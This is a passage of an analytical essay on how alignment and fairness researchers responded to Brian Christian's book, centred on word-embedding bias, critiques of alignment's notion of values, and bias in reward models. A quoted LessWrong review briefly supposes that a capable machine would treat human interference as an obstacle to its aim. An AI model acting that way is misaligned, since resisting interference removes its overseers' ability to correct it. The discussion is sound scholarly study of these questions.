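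The remaining passage is more like the nurse example. A medical program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The pattern was real, because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the program to decide whom to treat at home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. In both examples, a program learned a true correlation that is a bad basis for decisions. But nobody wants asthmatics sent home, whereas some people have good reasons to leave stereotypes in an embedding, so a writer who needs an undisputed failure that could also hurt people might reasonably prefer the asthma rule. Shah quoted the asthma rule to show why people should be able to inspect what a program has learned.

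A second reviewer gave word2vec a little more attention. In *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss alignment, the reviewer admits to combing the book for errors and reluctantly calls it "fantastic". The reviewer begins the passage on embeddings by asking what would happen if people simply told a computer to do the right thing. The reviewer writes that this instruction is in English, and that English is sexist, as anyone can see by running it through word2vec and doing arithmetic on the result.

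The reviewer then treats the nurse example as a choice between accuracy and fairness. Nurses are overwhelmingly female, so in this view a language must either reflect this and be sexist or ignore it and be inaccurate. The review's earlier discussion of parole presents the same dilemma. If race helps predict who will reoffend, the most accurate program will treat Black and white prisoners with identical records differently, and a program that treats them the same will make more mistakes.

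The reviewer's dilemma applies better to parole than to embeddings. A parole program predicts something that later happens or doesn't, so its accuracy has a clear meaning. Word2vec predicts words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from most of its vocabulary with almost no loss on standard tests. The dilemma also hardly applies to the association between African American names and unpleasant words, which isn't a fact about the people who have those names.

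Embedding bias is also a weaker example of misalignment if it is seen as a trade-off, because the problem is then that people want two incompatible things. The reviewer seems to have treated bias and alignment as separate subjects, and writes that "the heart of the alignment problem" is that a capable machine pursuing some aim in the real world will treat human interference as an obstacle.

The present-day material nevertheless helped to win the reviewer over. When someone asked in the comments about the initial hostility, the reviewer described repeatedly hearing the same shaky argument that machine learning will soon surpass people and then accidentally turn the universe into paperclips. The reviewer had expected more of this from Christian but found a book full of ideas that had passed practical tests. The commenters argued about the gorilla labels, particularly whether the same software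 had also labelled white people as dogs and seals, and none of them discussed word2vec.

Peter McCluskey made the most use of the example, in a 2021 review on the blog Bayesian Investor. He says he was initially sceptical of the focus on existing AI, because most writers who choose it miss how catastrophic an AI able to subjugate people could be. Under the heading "Is Alignment Hard?", he writes that any system that learns from a broad range of text will pick up the stereotype about doctors and nurses, and that people will find it hard to use the system without helping to perpetuate the stereotype.

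McCluskey was more interested in how to remove the bias than in the bias itself. Christian described debiasing in enough detail that McCluskey could mostly have programmed it himself, at least for a simple system. But the trouble with words such as "grandfathered" and "rabbi" led him to conclude that we are "stuck trying to choose which viewpoint to favor". He added that word embeddings were the easy case because they only learn what words mean, whereas in a system with other goals the relevant knowledge would probably be spread out and harder to find.

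This is a good use of the example because it doesn't require an embedding to have aims. If people can't agree on a correct list of neutral words, they will have at least as much trouble writing down everything they want from a more capable machine. McCluskey came to respect the book much more than he had expected, and recommended it to almost anyone as an introduction to AI risk. He didn't say he had come to think bias was as serious as losing control of AI.

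Robert Wiblin skipped the bias chapters in his nearly three-hour interview with Christian. He had prepared questions on them, but time was short and he thought his listeners might already know about such problems from the news. Late in the conversation, Christian explained that he had put bias first as an "on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about AI safety. Once they had seen real cases, he could gently turn their attention to "that sort of thing but worse". Wiblin liked this approach and said that we have to fix today's problems and then the ones that come after them.

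Wiblin accepted the comparison but treated bias as introductory material that informed listeners could skip because they were already familiar with it. He may well have been right about his audience. But a fairness researcher could dislike the word "on-ramp", because it suggests that bias is mainly a way into another subject.

Four responses is a small sample, and all four came from people who liked the book. LessWrong paid for one review, and Wiblin is an interviewer, not an alignment researcher. Christian also mentioned people who told him off the record that the research agenda he was describing wouldn't produce results. People who speak off the record don't usually publish reviews, so the written responses probably make alignment researchers look friendlier to the book than they were.

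### Responses to the embedding research

The closest thing to a reply from the fairness side is an endorsement on Christian's website, in which Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, praises his survey of the "AI fairness" community and of its "philosophical quandaries and limitations". This is weak evidence, because publishers collect endorsements to sell books. O'Neil is also praising how well Christian describes fairness research, and she doesn't say whether she thinks that research belongs to the same project as AI safety.

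Other writers responded to the embedding papers themselves. Ben Schmidt, a historian who uses word embeddings to study texts, discussed the homemaker paper and the first draft of the WEAT paper in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016). He asked who is responsible for a biased embedding before most alignment authors had heard of biased embeddings, though he isn't a fairness researcher in the usual sense and doesn't mention alignment.

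Schmidt thought that the WEAT draft moved too easily from similarity between vectors to meaning. He wrote that an embedding is a compressed table of which words appear together and can't prove a theory of meaning on its own. He also objected to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' suggestion that researchers should first assume people absorb prejudice from patterns in language, and look for an institutional or deliberate cause only after ruling this out. Schmidt replied that finding bias in language doesn't show that language is its source. The draft also traced prejudice to a preference for one's own group, which he thought a poor explanation of the flower and insect test. He suggested that people have more in common with insects than with flowers, even though they prefer flowers.

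Schmidt criticized how both teams handled responsibility. Taken to its limit, the homemaker paper implied that engineers could remove any prejudice with linear algebra once someone had named it. The WEAT draft was more modest and called for cognitive scientists to be involved. Schmidt admired the modesty but worried that it excused engineers from acting. He argued that engineers don't need a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program needs debiasing, and that if they have to consult one before changing an embedding, they will, in practice, do nothing.

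Schmidt also noted that the dispute depends partly on how intelligent an embedding seems. If it knows what words mean, perhaps people should teach it to avoid prejudice, as they teach each other, but if its contents are rather arbitrary, however well it works, engineers may as well improve it directly. Writers who present word2vec as a machine that has absorbed our norms treat it as knowing what words mean, usually without arguing that it does.

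Researchers who study language software were more critical of their own field. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in such software, 54 of them about embeddings. It sorted the papers by the harm each gave as its motivation and by what its technique measured or reduced. Thirty papers gave allocative harms, such as unfair access to jobs or credit, as a motivation, but only four had a technique that dealt with such harms. A third of the papers stated several motivations, and 16 per cent had only vague ones or none.

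Researchers who studied embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by harms that nobody had measured. Typically they found a stereotype and then imagined its effect on software that filters résumés. Blodgett and colleagues use a sentence from the homemaker paper as one of their examples. They are kinder to WEAT, since it at least builds on established work in psychology, but they also use it to show how loosely researchers talk about "racial bias". The phrase covers names that lie near unpleasant words, programs that rate the emotion in a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and filters that find African American English more offensive. The filters harm people because of how they write, while in the other two cases the harm comes from what someone has written about them.

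This criticism also applies to alignment authors who borrowed the example, although Blodgett and colleagues don't discuss them. When Gabriel and Ghazavi wrote, without giving a source, that stereotyped language software had disadvantaged women, they too inferred an unmeasured effect from a measured stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in themselves. Researchers who follow this advice can still compare bias with misalignment, but they can't treat a stereotype merely as a sign of a worse harm.

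Christian had asked what to do if the world itself is biased. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) raised a related doubt about whether the very large datasets used to train language models give a fair picture of the world. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that at most 15 per cent were women or girls. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The developers of one widely used collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which probably removed many pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.

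If they are right, a stereotype in a model isn't simply one that "we" hold, and whoever collected the text bears some of the responsibility. They also point out that a trained model stays the same while people's views change, a danger they call "value-lock". This matters to anyone who hopes to teach machines values from writing.

Bender and colleagues think that demonstrations of bias are extremely valuable as warnings, but that auditors can't use them to certify a model as safe. An auditor has to know beforehand which groups to ask about, and most studies start from the categories in American law. The measuring tools can also be biased. One popular program for detecting abusive comments rates sentences as more abusive when they merely name a marginalised group. People also disagree about some definitions. Men and women, for example, differ considerably over what counts as sexual harassment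 online, so any program that detects it will apply a definition that some people reject.

### Criticism of alignment research

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe took three problems from a 2016 alignment paper by Amodei and colleagues and matched them with real failures. They probably wrote the paper around 2020, the date of the newest work they cite. They were at the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford cofounded.

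They used two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration, the problem of how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to identify her crossing the road while the driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers also had a way to check on their drivers but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in 2016, a Tesla driver could have overridden the Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. In both cases, people didn't use a safety feature as its designers had assumed.

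The third case is about oversight. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson that was supposed to advise doctors. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved an important new drug based on evidence from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

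Raji and Dobbe accept that the safety vocabulary covers a range of real problems. They object to its focus on the designer's intentions, because a company may know that its product harms someone else and sell it anyway. Their example is Netflix, which published viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over privacy. They want the people a system affects to have a say in what counts as safe.

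They don't mention word embeddings or any case of software stereotyping people, though Raji has studied bias in face recognition. Their objection is still relevant to the comparison. If misalignment means a departure from what designers want, a hiring program that discriminates with its owner's approval isn't misaligned, and a fairness researcher has good reason to reject the label.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what alignment researchers mean by "values". They chose four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it specifies whose values.

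Some of the results follow, with how often the readers agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects that agreement for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values to follow | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
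| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Describes values without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues give the average agreement as around 85 per cent, but the 15 figures they list average about 70. The last two rows are too uncertain to rely on. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers said how many people had rated the models' answers, which contradicts their figure of 77 per cent for papers with human raters that didn't say. Even if all 94 had used human raters, only about 22 could have given a number.

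The choice of starting papers also made it likely that the papers citing them would rely on preferences, since all four are about learning from people's judgements of a model's answers and one has "human preferences" in its title. A sample that began with philosophers such as Gabriel would probably contain more principles and definitions. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into this kind of training, and they don't present their sample as complete.

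The finding that few of these papers specify whose values they mean is harder to explain away. DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, one of the papers quoted, calls its approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". Smart and colleagues worry that if the field puts off such questions, it will end up with a narrow idea of values that nobody chose. They suggest that it learn from anthropologists, who study what people value in particular societies.

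They cite neither Christian's book nor the homemaker and WEAT papers, so they are criticizing alignment in general rather than the word-embedding example. Their criticism resembles Blodgett and colleagues' complaint that many papers on bias left the harm unclear and most ignored relevant research outside their own field. Writers who call biased software misaligned "with our values" can therefore repeat the omissions of both fields by specifying neither the harm nor the values.

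### How far apart the two fields are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides broader evidence than any set of reviews. Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics, and examined their co-authorship. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

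The division may be less sharp than that. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as links between people who work only on safety or only on ethics, but this seems inconsistent with their classing 51 per cent of the authors in the network as mixed. An author needs only one keyword from the other field's list to be classed as mixed. Researchers can also read and respect work by people they never write with. The study shows that the fields mostly work separately, which fits the scarcity of replies to Christian, but it can't show what either field thought of his comparison.

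Christian later took alignment research to a fairness conference with *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings so that developers can train a language model on the predictions. The researchers had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", up to about 256,000 answers for each model.

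In one model, "love" scored 4.3, while "blacks" scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The researchers found that reward models systematically penalised references to groups such as Jews and gay people in longer answers too. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. If raters often see a group's name in hateful answers and mark those answers down, a model could learn to penalise the name. The program for detecting abusive comments that Bender and colleagues describe has a similar fault.

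The explanation is tentative, and the question is an odd one to ask a reward model. But developers use reward models to represent human approval, so bias in them is much more closely connected to alignment than bias in word2vec was. A language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning some groups at all, which fairness researchers would call a representational harm and alignment researchers a faulty objective.
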